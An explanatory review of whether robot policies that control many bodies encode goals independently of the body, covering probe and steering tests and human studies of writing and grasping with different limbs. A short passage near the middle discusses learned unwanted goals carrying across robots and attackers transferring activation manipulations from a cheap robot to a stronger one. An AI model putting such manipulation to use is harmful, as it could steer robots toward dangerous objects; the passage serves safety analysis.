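# Do robot policies that control many bodies represent goals independently of the body?

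## The question and the tests that could answer it

A robot policy is a rule that converts readings from a robot's cameras and joint sensors into motor commands. Engineers used to build or train a separate policy for each robot. Laboratories now train single neural networks on recordings from many robots, and the same network can then control a light table-top arm, a heavy industrial arm or a humanoid. Such a network is called a cross-embodiment policy, where "embodiment", or "body", means the joints, limbs, gripper and sensors of one robot.

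Suppose two robots with quite different arms run the same network, and both put a cup in a sink. The network may represent "cup into sink" with a pattern of numbers that is the same for both robots, and use other numbers to handle the differences between the arms. Or it may use a separate pattern for each arm, with nothing in common except where the cup ends up. Watching the robots can't distinguish these two cases, so testing which is true requires experiments on the inside of the network.

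### From an instruction to two different arms

Most of these networks are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and an instruction in words and output robot actions. Nearly all the leading VLAs start from a vision-language model already trained on pictures and text, according to the survey *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). A good example is Physical Intelligence's π0.7, which Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) describe in detail in *π0.7*.

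When someone types "put the cup in the sink", the model receives these words, up to four camera views and the current positions of the robot's joints. An image encoder turns each picture into a list of vectors, the words are also turned into vectors, and a small linear layer turns the joint positions into one more vector. All of these enter the vision-language backbone, a network of about four billion parameters that began as Google's Gemma 3. Each layer can pass information between vectors, so the vector for the word "cup" can come to include information about where the cup is in the picture. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations, and if the model represents a goal, it does so in these activations.

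The movement comes from a separate, smaller part called the action expert, which has 860 million parameters. It takes the backbone's activations as input and uses flow matching to produce an action chunk, a run of 50 successive commands. The chunk starts as random noise, and the action expert refines it in five steps. Each step replaces the current chunk A with A + δ·v(A, o), where v is the direction of change the action expert predicts, o is all the model's observations and instructions, and δ is the step size. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, then takes new pictures and repeats the process.

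A word in the prompt determines which kind of command the model outputs. With "joint", it outputs a target angle for every joint. With "ee", for end effector (the gripper or hand at the end of the arm), it outputs a target position and orientation for the gripper, and a standard numerical routine called inverse kinematics finds joint angles that achieve them. Physical Intelligence collected much of its data on lightweight six-joint arms and tested transfer on a pair of UR5e arms, which are longer and much heavier, stand at the sides of the table instead of along one edge, and take 20 commands a second where the company's other robots take 50. According to Ai and colleagues, the UR5e needs a different manipulation strategy. It may have to approach the cup from a different side and grip a different part of it. So the two kinds of arm may move in very different ways even when they get the same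 instruction and the cup ends up in the same sink.

The backbone of π0.7 could represent the body as well as the goal. Its inputs include the joint positions and camera images of the arm, and during training it also learns to predict actions in a coarser coded form. Training blocks the action expert's error signal from altering the backbone, but the backbone can still learn about the body from these other sources. The architecture therefore doesn't establish that the backbone represents the goal and only the action expert represents the body.

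### How bodies with different joints share one network

A network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, but robots vary in how many joints they have. The crudest remedy is padding. In *π0* (2024), Physical Intelligence's earlier model, every list of joint positions and every command has 18 slots, enough for the largest robot in the data, which has two six-joint arms, two grippers, a mobile base and a torso that moves up and down. A single UR5e fills 7 slots, a Franka arm fills 8, and zeros fill the rest. Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 has 132 slots and a mask that marks which ones are in use. *HUMANO* (2026), a benchmark for humanoid robots, represents a Unitree G1 in this format with 46 numbers for its state and 78 for its actions. Padding makes the lists the same length, but the third slot can still mean different things on two arms, and the zeros at the end reveal which robot is connected.

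The meaning of an end-effector command depends less on the robot, since "ten centimetres to the left" is the same place whichever arm moves there. *X-VLA* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) converts the actions of all its robots into a gripper position, a rotation and an open-or-closed bit. But *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same commanded displacement can have different physical results on different robots, and that a hand with a different number of fingers may need a different grasp even when the goal is still "lift the cup".

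Designers can also give each body some layers of its own. In *GR00T N1* (2025), a small network for each body maps that body's states and actions to vectors of a common length, which a shared transformer then processes. Other models put the body-specific layers at the output. Some methods learn a common code for movements, called the latent action, instead of using one chosen by hand.

The remaining approach is to give the network a label identifying its body. The label may be a sentence describing the hardware or a soft prompt, a set of initially random vectors that training adjusts separately for each data source. Zheng and colleagues compared private output layers, private input layers, written descriptions and soft prompts on data from seven hardware set-ups, and found training most stable with soft prompts. When they first mixed the robots' data without such measures, success on a simulated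 benchmark fell from 39.6% to 25.0%. In the full model, adding soft prompts raised success on that benchmark from 64.6% to 73.8%. *OmniAct* (Krishna, 2026) uses the newest and most detailed of these labels, a graph of the robot's joints, their axes and connections, placed in the camera's view of the scene. Its policy was trained on a million computer-generated bodies. On bodies and scenes held out of training, it succeeded in 63.0% of episodes, against 57.9% for the strongest baseline and 17.8% for π0.5, and it adopted different strategies for differently built robots.

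These choices affect where in the network to expect information about the body. If only the output layer is specific to each robot, the earlier layers could in principle carry no information about the robot beyond what the cameras and joint sensors supply. A soft prompt deliberately adds information about the body early in the network. Zheng and colleagues nonetheless call their pretrained backbone embodiment-agnostic, and their success rates support that description if it means that the backbone adapts quickly to a new robot. Such a backbone can still represent "cup" differently for each arm.

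### Three things called a goal

*Toward Unified Robot Learning* (Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy as a probability distribution π(a | h, c) over the next actions a, given the history h of what the robot has observed and done and a context c. The context can be an instruction, a picture of the desired result, a reward or a description of the body. The goal and the body may therefore both enter the policy through c, and the formula doesn't specify whether the policy then represents them separately. The formula also covers only one of the things people mean by a robot's goal.

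The *instructed goal* is what the user asked for: cup, sink. It is a fact about the prompt.

The *encoded goal* is an outcome that the activations represent. The word "cup" in the prompt will leave some trace in the activations whatever the robot does, so that trace is poor evidence of an encoded outcome. Better evidence would be a pattern that is the same for "put the cup in the sink", a paraphrase without the word "cup", and a photograph of the cup in the sink.

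A robot's *pursued goal* is the outcome its behaviour tends towards. We can find it by changing the circumstances and seeing which outcome stays the same. If the cup moves to the left and the gripper follows, and the robot takes a detour to the sink when its path is blocked, then its pursued goal is to get the cup into the sink. If the gripper instead goes to where the cup usually stands, the robot is pursuing something else or merely repeating a movement. Researchers who study human movement call reaching the same goal with different movements or limbs *motor equivalence*.

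The goal a robot pursues can easily differ from the one it was instructed to pursue. Ai and colleagues report that if a robot always did the same thing in a given scene during training, a model will often repeat that habit regardless of the instruction. They tested for this with a task they call reverse bussing. In the training data, robots clear a table by putting rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, and the test instruction asks for the opposite. π0.7 did markedly better at this than its predecessors, which tended to follow the habit. The pursued goal can also differ from the encoded one, because a robot can follow a habit that no part of its network represents as an outcome. When someone claims that a policy's goals are independent of its body, it helps to ask whether they measured the instructed, encoded or pursued goal.

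### Four tests

A readout test checks whether the goal can be read from the policy's activations at all. Researchers usually train a probe, a simple classifier, on the activations without changing the policy. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) uses a typical method. It records one layer's activations over many runs, labels every moment with the property of interest, and fits a linear function that predicts the label from the activations. Good experiments hold the rest of the scene fixed. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) uses ten scenes with six possible target objects each and changes only the instruction within a scene, so the probe cannot guess the target from the scene.

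Robot models pass this test easily. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) found that a linear probe could recover task information from every architecture it examined. Unfortunately, a network can pass without having learned anything. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, prove that a sufficiently large network with random weights also allows accurate linear probes. In their simulation, linear probes were as accurate on a random network about a hundred units wide as on a trained one.

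A **cross-body readout** trains the probe on activations from one robot, then applies it unchanged to another. The idea comes from neuroscience. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) recorded neurons in monkeys that had to work out which of two unannounced sets of rules was in force. They trained a classifier to identify this context from some kinds of trial, such as rewarded ones, and tested it on kinds left out of training. If the neurons responded to each kind of trial with an unrelated random pattern, a classifier could still learn context from examples of every kind, but it would fail completely on a new kind. The classifier did not fail, and Bernardi and colleagues called a variable that passes this test "abstract". The cross-body probe applies the same test with robots in place of kinds of trial.

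Passing this test is much stronger evidence than passing the readout test. However, in the simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues, probes on random networks also began to carry over to new conditions once the networks were very wide, so an untrained copy of the policy is a sensible control.

A **redirection** test changes the representation and checks whether the robot then pursues a different goal. This can show that the robot uses the information, whereas a probe can only show that the information is present. In activation injection, researchers record activations in one run, say with the instruction "cup", and write them over the activations of another run, say with the instruction "sponge". A sparse autoencoder (SAE) allows finer changes. It is a second network trained to reconstruct the activations from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. If one feature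 responds to cups, researchers can turn it up or down and leave the others unchanged. The robot passes if it pursues the cup, in the sense given above, wherever the cup is. Merely replaying the movement of the recorded run does not count.

In a **cross-body redirection** test, researchers repeat the change that redirected one robot, this time while the network drives a different robot. They then check whether the second robot goes after the same object with movements suited to its own body. If it does, that is the most direct evidence that an encoded goal is both in use and independent of the body.

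A policy could pass the test of redirection on a single robot and fail the test of cross-body readout, or the reverse, so the four tests are not strictly ordered. Cross-body redirection requires the properties that both of these tests measure.

### A worked example with two goals and two bodies

A minimal example shows what these tests can and cannot detect. Let the goal g be +1 for the cup and −1 for the sponge, and let the body b be +1 for a light arm and −1 for a heavy one. Two hypothetical networks control both arms flawlessly and differ only in their internal representations.

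| Goal g | Body b | Factorised code (g, b) | Entangled code g·b |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (cup) | +1 (light arm) | (+1, +1) | +1 |
| −1 (sponge) | +1 (light arm) | (−1, +1) | −1 |
| +1 (cup) | −1 (heavy arm) | (+1, −1) | −1 |
| −1 (sponge) | −1 (heavy arm) | (−1, −1) | +1 |

With the code (g, b), a probe trained on the light arm learns the rule "positive first number means cup", because the first number determines the goal and the second is constant on that arm. The rule is also right every time on the heavy arm. A different probe can identify the arm from the second number, also without error. This code is factorised, meaning that goal and body can both be read from it and each can change without affecting the other.

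With the code g·b, a probe trained on the light arm learns that positive means cup, while a new probe trained on the heavy arm learns that negative means cup. Each is always right on its own arm, but the first probe is always wrong when applied to the heavy arm. The code is entangled because the way it represents the goal depends on which body is acting. The network can still control both arms perfectly if the action expert identifies the arm from other information, such as the joint positions, since it can then multiply g·b by b to recover g.

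Being able to read the goal within each body does not prove that the goal is represented independently of the body, since the entangled code also allows this. Goals can be independent even when the body is readable, as in the factorised code, where the goal probe transfers between bodies without loss. If cup and sponge are equally common, the number g·b by itself carries no information about the arm, so failing to find the body in a set of activations is no evidence that the goals in it are independent of the body.

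The same two codes show what an intervention has to do. Under the factorised code, setting the first number to +1 sends either arm to the cup. Under the entangled code, setting the number to +1 sends the light arm to the cup and the heavy arm to the sponge. But flipping the sign switches either arm to the other object under both codes, so a successful transfer would not show which code the policy uses. A cross-body redirection therefore has to install a particular goal, preferably one of several. It should also leave the record of the body unchanged, or the heavy arm may receive commands meant for the light one.

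Real activations lie between these extremes, and Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, supply the general formula. Their variables are the shape and colour of objects, but any two properties with values ±1 will do. With goal and body in their place, write the activations as g·u + b·w + g·b·v plus noise, where u, w and v are perpendicular directions in the space of activations. On the light arm, going from sponge to cup moves the activations along u + v; on the heavy arm, along u − v. The cosine of the angle between these two movements is

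α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν), with ν = |v|² / |u|².

The factorised code has ν = 0 and α = 1. The code g·b has no u, which gives α = −1. When the two parts are equally strong, α is 0 and a transferred probe performs at chance. Yang and colleagues show that the probe's error on the new body is roughly Φ(−kα), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and k measures how far apart the two goals lie relative to the noise. For k = 2, the error is about 2% at α = 1, 16% at α = 0.5, 50% at α = 0 and 98% at α = −1. A little entanglement therefore raises the error only modestly, and a probe that fails by performing at chance should be distinguished from one that reliably picks the wrong goal. The formula assumes that the experimenter moves the probe's threshold to the midpoint of the new body's activations. Without that step, an offset between two robots can make the transfer fail even when u is identical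 for both.

Both sorts of failure occur in practice. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained to detect a language model's correct answers on one task fail on others because the probe directions for different tasks are nearly perpendicular (α near 0). More elaborate probes did not help. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (2026) reports an example of the inverted kind, in which a classifier that learned to tell left from right for the prey a person was chasing carried over to the prey the person was not chasing, but with its axis reversed.

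One suggestion, made in the discussion of the forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, is that entanglement is partly an accident. A network that computes many features at once may compute one slightly differently when another is present, and a probe can detect the difference. Yang and colleagues derive a more specific result for simple linear networks, in which the final α depends on how strongly the two variables interact in the inputs and in the outputs the network must learn, and reaches 1 if the interaction is absent from either. If this applies to robots, policies that output gripper positions should have more factorised codes than those that output joint angles, because going for the cup instead of the sponge shifts the gripper's target by about the same amount on any arm but changes the joint angles differently on each. VLAs are very different from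 simple linear networks, so this prediction is only a guess, though one worth testing.

### Unwanted goals and deliberate manipulation

The same discussion gives a standard example of an unintended goal. Agents in a small grid world learn to collect shields because monsters are nearly always present and shields help the score. They keep collecting shields when moved to a world without monsters. A robot policy could acquire a similar preference from its training data, and a cross-embodiment policy carries any such preference to every machine it runs on. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) describes a model offered over the internet, from $3 an hour, for two-armed robots it has never controlled.

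If such a model encodes goals in a factorised way, an unwanted goal learned on one robot can carry over to another. A probe that detects when an arm is heading for something forbidden would need training on only one robot, and an edit that removes the unwanted goal would remove it from every robot. If the encoding is entangled, finding no unwanted goal on one body is weak evidence that another has none. In the worst case, α = −1, the probe misses the forbidden movements on the second robot, and an edit that steers the first robot away from a knife steers the second towards it.

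A factorised code would also save work for attackers. Dream Labs says a capable two-armed set-up can cost as little as $2,000. If the code is factorised, someone with access to a model's activations could work out a manipulation on such a machine and then use it on a far stronger one, whereas with an entangled code they would have to start again for each body. This applies only to manipulating the internal representation. Changing the words of the instruction or putting a misleading picture in front of the camera doesn't require a shared code for goals, so the success of such a trick on two different robots is weak evidence that one exists.

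## People writing and grasping with different limbs

Physiologists wondered how one brain controls limbs as different as an arm and a leg long before engineers ran several robots from one network. The Russian physiologist Nikolai Bernstein gave the problem its modern form when he pointed out that the human body can move in far more ways than any task requires. An arm has seven main joint angles (three at the shoulder, one at the elbow, one in the forearm and two at the wrist), but six numbers specify the position and orientation of the hand, so you can raise and lower your elbow while holding a cup still. A reach towards the cup can also follow many different curves, at different speeds and with different combinations of muscles. Bernstein's degrees-of-freedom problem is the question of how the nervous system settles on one of these possibilities.

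An action can be described by its goal, its path or the muscle commands behind it. The goal is the outcome, such as the cup ending up in the sink. The path is the curve that the hand or pen traces through external space, together with its timing. The muscle commands determine how hard each muscle pulls at each moment. Many paths can lead to the same goal, and many sets of muscle commands can produce the same path. When someone does the same thing with a different limb, the muscle commands have to change, but the brain could keep either the goal or the path.

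Disturbing a movement can help show whether a person is following a stored path or pursuing a goal. Under Todorov and Jordan's theory of optimal feedback control, the nervous system corrects deviations mainly when they interfere with the task. Suppose someone nudges your arm as you reach for a cup. You were probably following a stored path if your hand returns to its original curve, and relying on something closer to a goal if it takes a new curve to the cup. But the classic evidence for motor equivalence consists of handwriting samples from people whose movements were not disturbed in this way.

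### Writing with the hand, the teeth and the foot

According to Wright's *Generalized Motor Programs* (1990), most authors who argue that motor plans are independent of the limb rely on two demonstrations. In 1972 P. A. Merton published a phrase written with the fingers and wrist next to a version about ten times larger, written with the elbow and shoulder of the same arm. A few years later Marc Raibert published the palindrome "Able was I ere I saw Elba" written five ways: with the dominant hand, with the same arm but an immobilised wrist, with the other hand, with the pen between the teeth, and with the pen taped to a foot. Both emphasised how similar the letters looked regardless of which part of the body moved the pen.

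*Writing legibility of selected effectors* (Hughes, Beanland and colleagues, 2020) describes Raibert's five writing samples as roughly equal in size, spacing and slant, but *Action Observation and Effector Independency* (Betti, Deceuninck and colleagues, 2019) says that writing with the foot comes out larger. A bigger worry is that one person produced all five samples.

Hughes and colleagues therefore asked 31 people aged 19 to 75 to write "Motor learning is fun" in the same five ways. Everyone had three attempts with each limb, and the researchers scored the best one from 1 to 5 by how many of its 18 letters they could read. The average was 5.00 for the dominant hand, 4.96 with the wrist held rigid, 4.77 for the other hand, 3.61 for the mouth and 2.74 for the foot. These scores are generous because the scorers knew the sentence. Foot writing often took up more than a page. A few people's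 samples all seemed to be the work of one writer, but most people's mouth and foot writing had no consistent style. Richard Schmidt, whose textbook had reprinted Raibert's samples since 1991, had already told one of the researchers that if people can't write with their feet, this should be made public.

Hughes and colleagues' scores show that Raibert's sample was exceptional. The researchers conclude that there is no general program for writing with different limbs, but the scores can't establish that, because a clumsy foot would write badly even if the plan were perfect.

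Wright's own experiment provides better evidence of what the limbs share, because it measured how people wrote as well as what the result looked like. Six right-handed students wrote their first names and a short equation on a digitising tablet that recorded the pen's position 110 times a second. They wrote small with the right hand, large with the right arm, and small with the left hand, with 20 repetitions in each condition. On half the trials, they could see their writing on a screen as they wrote.

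The overall shapes were again similar, but the details differed systematically. One student usually wrote the letter K with an ornate loop, which nearly vanished in left-handed writing. Writing with the left hand took 1.7 times as long as writing at the same size with the right. It also broke up into many more small strokes, with the number of extra stroke boundaries rising by 258% for names and 231% for equations.

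The right hand and the right arm had much more in common. If the arm replays the hand's movement on a larger scale, the factor by which the pen's path lengthens should equal the increase in duration multiplied by the increase in peak speed. For names, duration rose by a factor of 1.26 and peak speed by 1.75, which predicts a path 2.20 times as long. The actual path was 2.24 times as long. For the equation, the predicted factor was 2.38 but the actual one was 2.71, so the arm must have sped up and slowed down in a different pattern. Wright tentatively concludes that the two hands share only a very abstract representation of what the writing should look like, while the hand and arm on one side share something more detailed, especially for a well-practised name. Kelso and Zanone (2002) likewise suggest that the answer may depend on which level of representation one asks about.

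Wright also compares the brain to a forger. A forger can copy the outline of your signature without having learned to write it as you do, but a close look at the strokes and their timing will reveal the forgery. The brain might do something similar with the left hand, by remembering what the name looks like and drawing it bit by bit. That would explain the slow, fragmented strokes. It also suggests that the left hand should do much worse when the writer can't see the trace, but it didn't. However, people had to look up from their hands to see the trace on a screen behind the tablet, so hiding it may have made little difference.

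### Grasping with the mouth and the foot

Grasping should be a better test than writing, because holding an object is clearly different from the path that leads to it. When people reach for an object, their fingers open wider than the object, more so for larger objects, and then close around it. In 1997 Umberto Castiello found that people's mouths follow a similar pattern when they eat cubes of cheese from a fork. He suggested that the hand and the mouth might share a motor plan.

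Quinlan and Culham (2015), in *Direct comparisons of hand and mouth kinematics during grasping, feeding and fork-feeding*, point out that the mouth in Castiello's experiment closed around the fork rather than the cheese, so it had to open wide to keep the teeth clear of the food. Castiello had also placed his markers on the lips, which can move separately from the teeth. Quinlan and Culham instead asked ten people to pick up mozzarella cubes 10, 20 or 30 mm wide between finger and thumb, bring them to the mouth, and hold them between the front teeth without biting in. Ten others did the same with a fork. The researchers measured the distance between the teeth using markers on the temple and chin, which they calibrated by having people bite on plastic blocks of known sizes.

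The hand opened about 11 to 27 mm wider than the cube, and this margin grew with the size of the cube. The mouth's margin was only about 4 to 11 mm and did not grow, with or without the fork. Both the hand and the mouth still open in advance and wider than the food requires, but the close match that Castiello reported seems to have depended partly on how people ate the cheese.

In *Are reaching and grasping effector-independent?*, Liu, Caracoglia and colleagues (2022) chose the foot to test whether a plan is independent of the limb. The foot has a different anatomy from the hand, lacks direct connections to the hand's motor area, and in most people has never grasped anything. The left hand would be a weak test because it has the same joints as the right hand, people constantly use the two together, and dense connections link the brain areas that control them. A plan that was originally specific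 to the right hand could reach the left through those connections. The mouth and hand-held tools have a similar weakness because they work together with the hand every day.

Fourteen people sat at a table and reached out to touch a block 30 cm away, 30 times with the hand and 30 times with the foot. The researchers tracked markers on the thumb and index finger, or on the first two toes. Twelve also grasped blocks 5, 10 and 15 mm wide. Two others had to drop out of the grasping task because they couldn't separate their toes.

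| Average measurement | Hand | Foot |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching: time to peak speed | 0.310 s | 0.321 s |
| Reaching: whole movement | 1.05 s | 1.16 s |
| Grasping: time to peak speed | 0.316 s | 0.320 s |
| Grasping: whole movement | 1.09 s | 1.58 s |
| Extra opening per extra mm of block width | 0.81 mm | 0.30 mm |
| Widest opening the digits can make | 143.2 mm | 44.8 mm |

The hand and foot sped up for almost exactly the same length of time, and nearly all the difference in duration came while they were slowing down. Researchers usually attribute the early part of a reach to a plan made in advance and the later part to corrections made during the movement, so Liu and colleagues (2022) conclude that the plan is independent of the limb. The toes also opened wider for wider blocks, although much later in the movement than the fingers. They opened to 43.0 mm on average, close to their maximum,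 so anatomy alone may explain why they adjusted less to block size than the fingers did.

The statistical support for equal acceleration times is modest. The Bayes factors of 0.32 for reaching and 0.28 for grasping mean that the data are three to four times as likely if hand and foot don't differ as if they do. The researchers also discarded 20% of the grasping trials for the foot, against 4.5% for the hand, so the foot's grasping figures come from the better attempts.

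### Brain areas that several limbs share

Behaviour can't show where two limbs begin to share a plan, so several groups have looked in the brain. Michel Rijntjes and colleagues scanned people's brains while they signed their names with the right index finger and with the right big toe. According to Betti and colleagues, both kinds of writing activated the hand's usual part of the premotor areas, which help to prepare movements, so writing with the toe apparently drew on something learned with the hand.

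In *Functional Anatomy of Writing with the Dominant Hand* (Horovitz, Gallea and colleagues, 2013), thirteen people wrote a sentence, drew zigzags and tapped, doing each task with the right hand, the left hand and the right foot. Averaged over the limbs, parts of the left premotor and parietal cortex, among other areas, were active for writing but not for zigzags. Writing with the right hand produced additional activity in premotor and parietal cortex and in the cerebellum. Effort can't explain this additional activity, because writing with the right hand was one of the easiest of the nine combinations of task and limb. Writing with a practised hand therefore seems to use both a general representation of writing and one specific to that hand.

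But two limbs can activate the same area without using the same code there. A scanner measures blood flow through patches of tissue that each contain a huge number of neurons. A patch could be equally active for hand and foot even if its code were entangled, meaning that the pattern for a letter depended on the limb. Researchers need to compare the patterns for hand and foot to find out whether the code is shared.

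In *Hand Knob Area of Premotor Cortex Represents the Whole Body*, Willett, Deo and colleagues (2020) recorded from tiny electrodes implanted in two people with paralysis as part of a brain-computer interface trial. Most of the results come from a man known as T5, whom a spinal injury had paralysed from the neck down. On a cue, he tried to make one of many movements, such as bending a wrist or curling his toes. The electrodes were in an area that textbooks assign to the hand, but the neurons there responded to movements of the face, head, arms and legs.

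The researchers averaged the firing rates for each movement, subtracted each side's overall mean to remove any constant signal for left or right, and correlated the results across the two sides of the body. Matching movements of the two arms had an average correlation of 0.52, compared with −0.07 for non-matching ones. For the legs, the figures were 0.73 and −0.14. Matching movements of arms and legs, such as closing the hand and curling the toes, also had similar patterns. Separate directions in the neural activity indicated which side of the body the participant was trying to move, and whether it was an arm or a leg. The left-right direction also distinguished the two sides for movements that weren't used to find it. A classifier identified the attempted arm and leg movements on both sides with 97.4% accuracy.

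This is close to a factorised code, with one part for the movement and another for the limb, but Willett and colleagues call it only partially compositional. If we treat their correlations as the α in Yang and colleagues' formula, ν = (1 − α)/(1 + α), the component that changes with the side of the body is about 0.32 times as strong as the shared one for the arms, and 0.16 times for the legs. A probe for the movement would therefore transfer from one side to the other with some loss.

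The same group later recorded from more sites and more people. *A mosaic of whole-body representations on the human precentral gyrus* reports that every site sampled represented the entire body, again with correlated patterns for matching movements of the four limbs. This correlation doesn't seem to hold throughout the motor system. Willett and colleagues cite recordings in which the patterns for the two arms were largely uncorrelated in monkeys' primary motor cortex, which lies closer to the muscles. Darrel Deo, who worked on both human studies, says in The Transmitter's *Single neuron recordings zoom into blurry map of human motor cortex* that his laboratory considers the human recording area to be premotor cortex.

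T5 had used both hands for decades before his injury. Liu, Vannuscorps and colleagues (2020), in *Evidence for an effector-independent action system from people born without hands*, avoided this problem by scanning four people who were born without hands and use their feet for everyday tasks. They reached for an object or grasped it with the right foot, while a comparison group used the right hand. Most people may imagine using a hand when they use a foot in a scanner, which could produce hand-like activity, but people born without hands have no experience of using hands to draw on.

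In the primary sensorimotor cortex, activity depended on the limb. In parts of the premotor and parietal cortex, it depended on the action, with stronger responses to reaching than to grasping in both groups. Along the top of the premotor cortex, activity shifted gradually from depending on the limb at the back to depending on the action at the front. The same principle extends to tool use, according to a later study that Teber describes in *How the Brain Constructs Human Tool-Using Abilities*.

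These results are good evidence that the brain can organise an area by action even in people who have never performed that action with a hand. They are weaker evidence for a common code. The researchers could tell reaching from grasping in the activity patterns of people who used their feet, but they did not apply a classifier trained on hand users to those patterns, which would have tested whether the two groups share a code. They also compared limbs between groups rather than within each person, and four people is a small group.

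### A shared path is not yet a shared goal

Even if the hand and foot share a representation, it could be of a path rather than a goal. *A Model for Motor Control and Learning* (Raibert, 1977) proposes that high-level processes describe a desired trajectory without considering the mechanics of any limb, and low-level processes translate it into commands for a particular limb. Neither level has to represent what the movement is for. Raibert applied this idea to a mechanical arm as part of the same project as his handwriting samples.

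*Bayesian Action–Perception Computational Model* (Gilet, Diard and Bessière, 2011) later presented a working example for handwriting. The program stores each letter as a sequence of at most 16 points, located where the pen starts or stops, turns sharply, or moves exactly horizontally or vertically. Each point consists of two coordinates and two velocities on the writing surface. To write, the program joins the points into a smooth curve and uses a separate model of the limb to calculate the joint movements that trace it. The program shows motor equivalence because the same list of points can guide a different limb when the limb model is swapped.

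Handwriting can hardly distinguish a goal from a path, because the goal is to produce a trace of a certain shape. A better test would be to ask someone to convey the same word by typing it or by writing it in capitals, which would change the path completely but keep the goal the same. The grasping experiments have a similar weakness. Liu and colleagues kept their block in one place and put nothing in the way, so each limb could have followed much the same plan for speeding up and slowing down every time.

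The movements that Willett and colleagues studied had no external goal. T5 tried to extend his wrist, but he wasn't trying to reach or move anything. His neurons coded the same kind of movement similarly across limbs. A kind of movement is more abstract than a muscle command, but it doesn't specify an object such as a cup or a sink. Reaching and grasping, the two actions in the study of people born without hands, are ways of acting on an object, but they also don't specify which object someone wants or where it should end up.

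Common mechanics could explain some of the similarities without any shared plan. Every limb that starts and ends at rest has to speed up and then slow down. According to referent control theory, which Liu and colleagues (2022) discuss, the brain sets the muscle lengths at which motor neurons become active. It doesn't specify the trajectory, which results from the interaction between the body and its surroundings. They acknowledge that they can't tell from their data whether this theory or a stored plan is correct. Mechanics is a less plausible explanation of the recordings from T5, since most of his attempted arm and leg movements produced little or no motion.

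Practice is harder to exclude as an explanation. Few people have grasped things with their toes, but most have spent years aiming their feet at stairs, balls and pedals, which could give hand and foot similar habits of reaching. People born without hands have practised reaching and grasping with their feet for most of their lives. Their scans show that the brain can develop areas organised by action without hands, but not how much of this organisation each person has to learn.

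It's also possible that the representation different limbs share is based on the hand, and so isn't neutral between them. Betti and colleagues showed people videos of someone grasping an object with the hand, foot, mouth, elbow or knee. Meanwhile, they stimulated the hand area of the viewer's motor cortex with magnetic pulses and measured the twitches in two hand muscles. For grasps with the hand, foot and elbow, one of these muscles responded significantly more than the other. They interpret this as a sign that we understand a grasp by reference to the limb that usually performs it, though some of their results didn't fit. Rijntjes's finding that signing with the toe drew on the hand's part of premotor cortex is consistent with this interpretation.

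### Using these experiments on robots

Experiments on people show that one controller can keep the kind of movement partly separate from the limb that makes it, even when the limbs are as different as an arm and a leg. So there is no general reason why a robot policy couldn't do the same. These experiments leave mostly open whether a policy could also keep an outcome separate from the body.

For testing robot policies, the designs of these studies are more useful than their results. A good test robot should, like the foot, have different joints from the others and little practice at the task. A second arm of nearly the same build would be as weak a test as the left hand. Horovitz and colleagues' nine combinations show how to separate the effect of the task from the effect of the limb, and Willett and colleagues' method of subtracting each side's mean is just as easy to apply to activations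 from two robots. Wright's forger shows why relying on success rates is risky. Two robots may both put the cup in the sink, one moving fluently and the other haltingly, and a record of their speeds and corrections would show the difference.

Researchers could also look for a robot version of the hand template. If most of the training data come from one light arm, the network might represent every task as that arm would do it and then adapt the result to other robots. Probes would then transfer between robots, but the representation could still fail for a task that only a robot with a different build can do. Similarly, two arms that receive commands as gripper positions might share a path in space, as Raibert's limbs do in his model. Moving the cup or blocking the usual route would rule this out.

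None of this is evidence about what trained networks do. A person's limbs belong to one body, with one spinal cord and one pair of eyes, and they develop together from birth. A robot policy learns from recordings of separate machines, and that training does not guarantee the organisation found in premotor cortex. However, researchers have far more control over a robot policy than over a person. They can overwrite its activations and run the same scene again, which nobody did in the human experiments described here. They can also choose which tasks each robot is trained on, leave out one combination of robot and task, and test whether the policy can still do it.

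## Skills carried over to a robot that never practised them

Physical Intelligence trained π0.7 on data that included light two-armed robots folding laundry and a pair of UR5e arms doing other jobs, but no UR5e arms folding anything. When Ai and colleagues laid a T-shirt in front of the UR5e arms, the policy folded it in 80% of attempts.

Training had covered the task and the robot separately, so something the network learned from the light arms must have worked on the heavy ones too. It might be a representation of a folded shirt or a way of moving a gripper over cloth. Generated pictures of what its cameras should see next also helped π0.7 during the test.

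### Folding laundry on heavier arms

Folding was the hardest of several transfer tests. Ai and colleagues also ran two earlier models from the same company, π0.5 and π0.6, on the easier tests.

| Task | Robots that supplied data for the task | Test robot | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | Several types: mobile, fixed and one-armed | Light two-armed robot | All three models did well |
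| Putting a pouch in a backpack; nesting food containers | Two-armed UR5e | Light two-armed robot | π0.6 and π0.7 did well, π0.5 very poorly |
| Putting shirts in a paper bag | Light two-armed robot | Single UR5e arm | π0.7 did much better than the others |
| Folding towels and T-shirts | Light two-armed robot | Two-armed UR5e | π0.7 succeeded |

π0.7 moved the UR5e differently from the light robot. People operating the light robot often tilt the gripper and press the cloth against the table before lifting it. On the UR5e, π0.7 grasped the cloth from straight above, which suits how those arms stand over the table. In the bagging task, the light robot has to hold the bag open with one arm and insert the shirt with the other, whereas the UR5e arm can reach far enough to pick up the shirt and place it in the bag by itself. A single arm couldn't have copied the two-armed method, so the robot's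 success is more impressive than its choice of strategy.

For comparison with π0.7's 80% success rate, ten of the company's most experienced operators tried to fold the shirt by remote control. They had spent an average of 375 hours operating robots, including the light one, but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e. Each had three attempts and no warm-up. They succeeded 80.6% of the time and earned 90.9% of the available points, against 80% and 85.6% for π0.7. With only thirty attempts, the operators' true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 90%. The UR5e is also awkward to steer remotely, so their scores are a poor measure of how well people know how to fold shirts.

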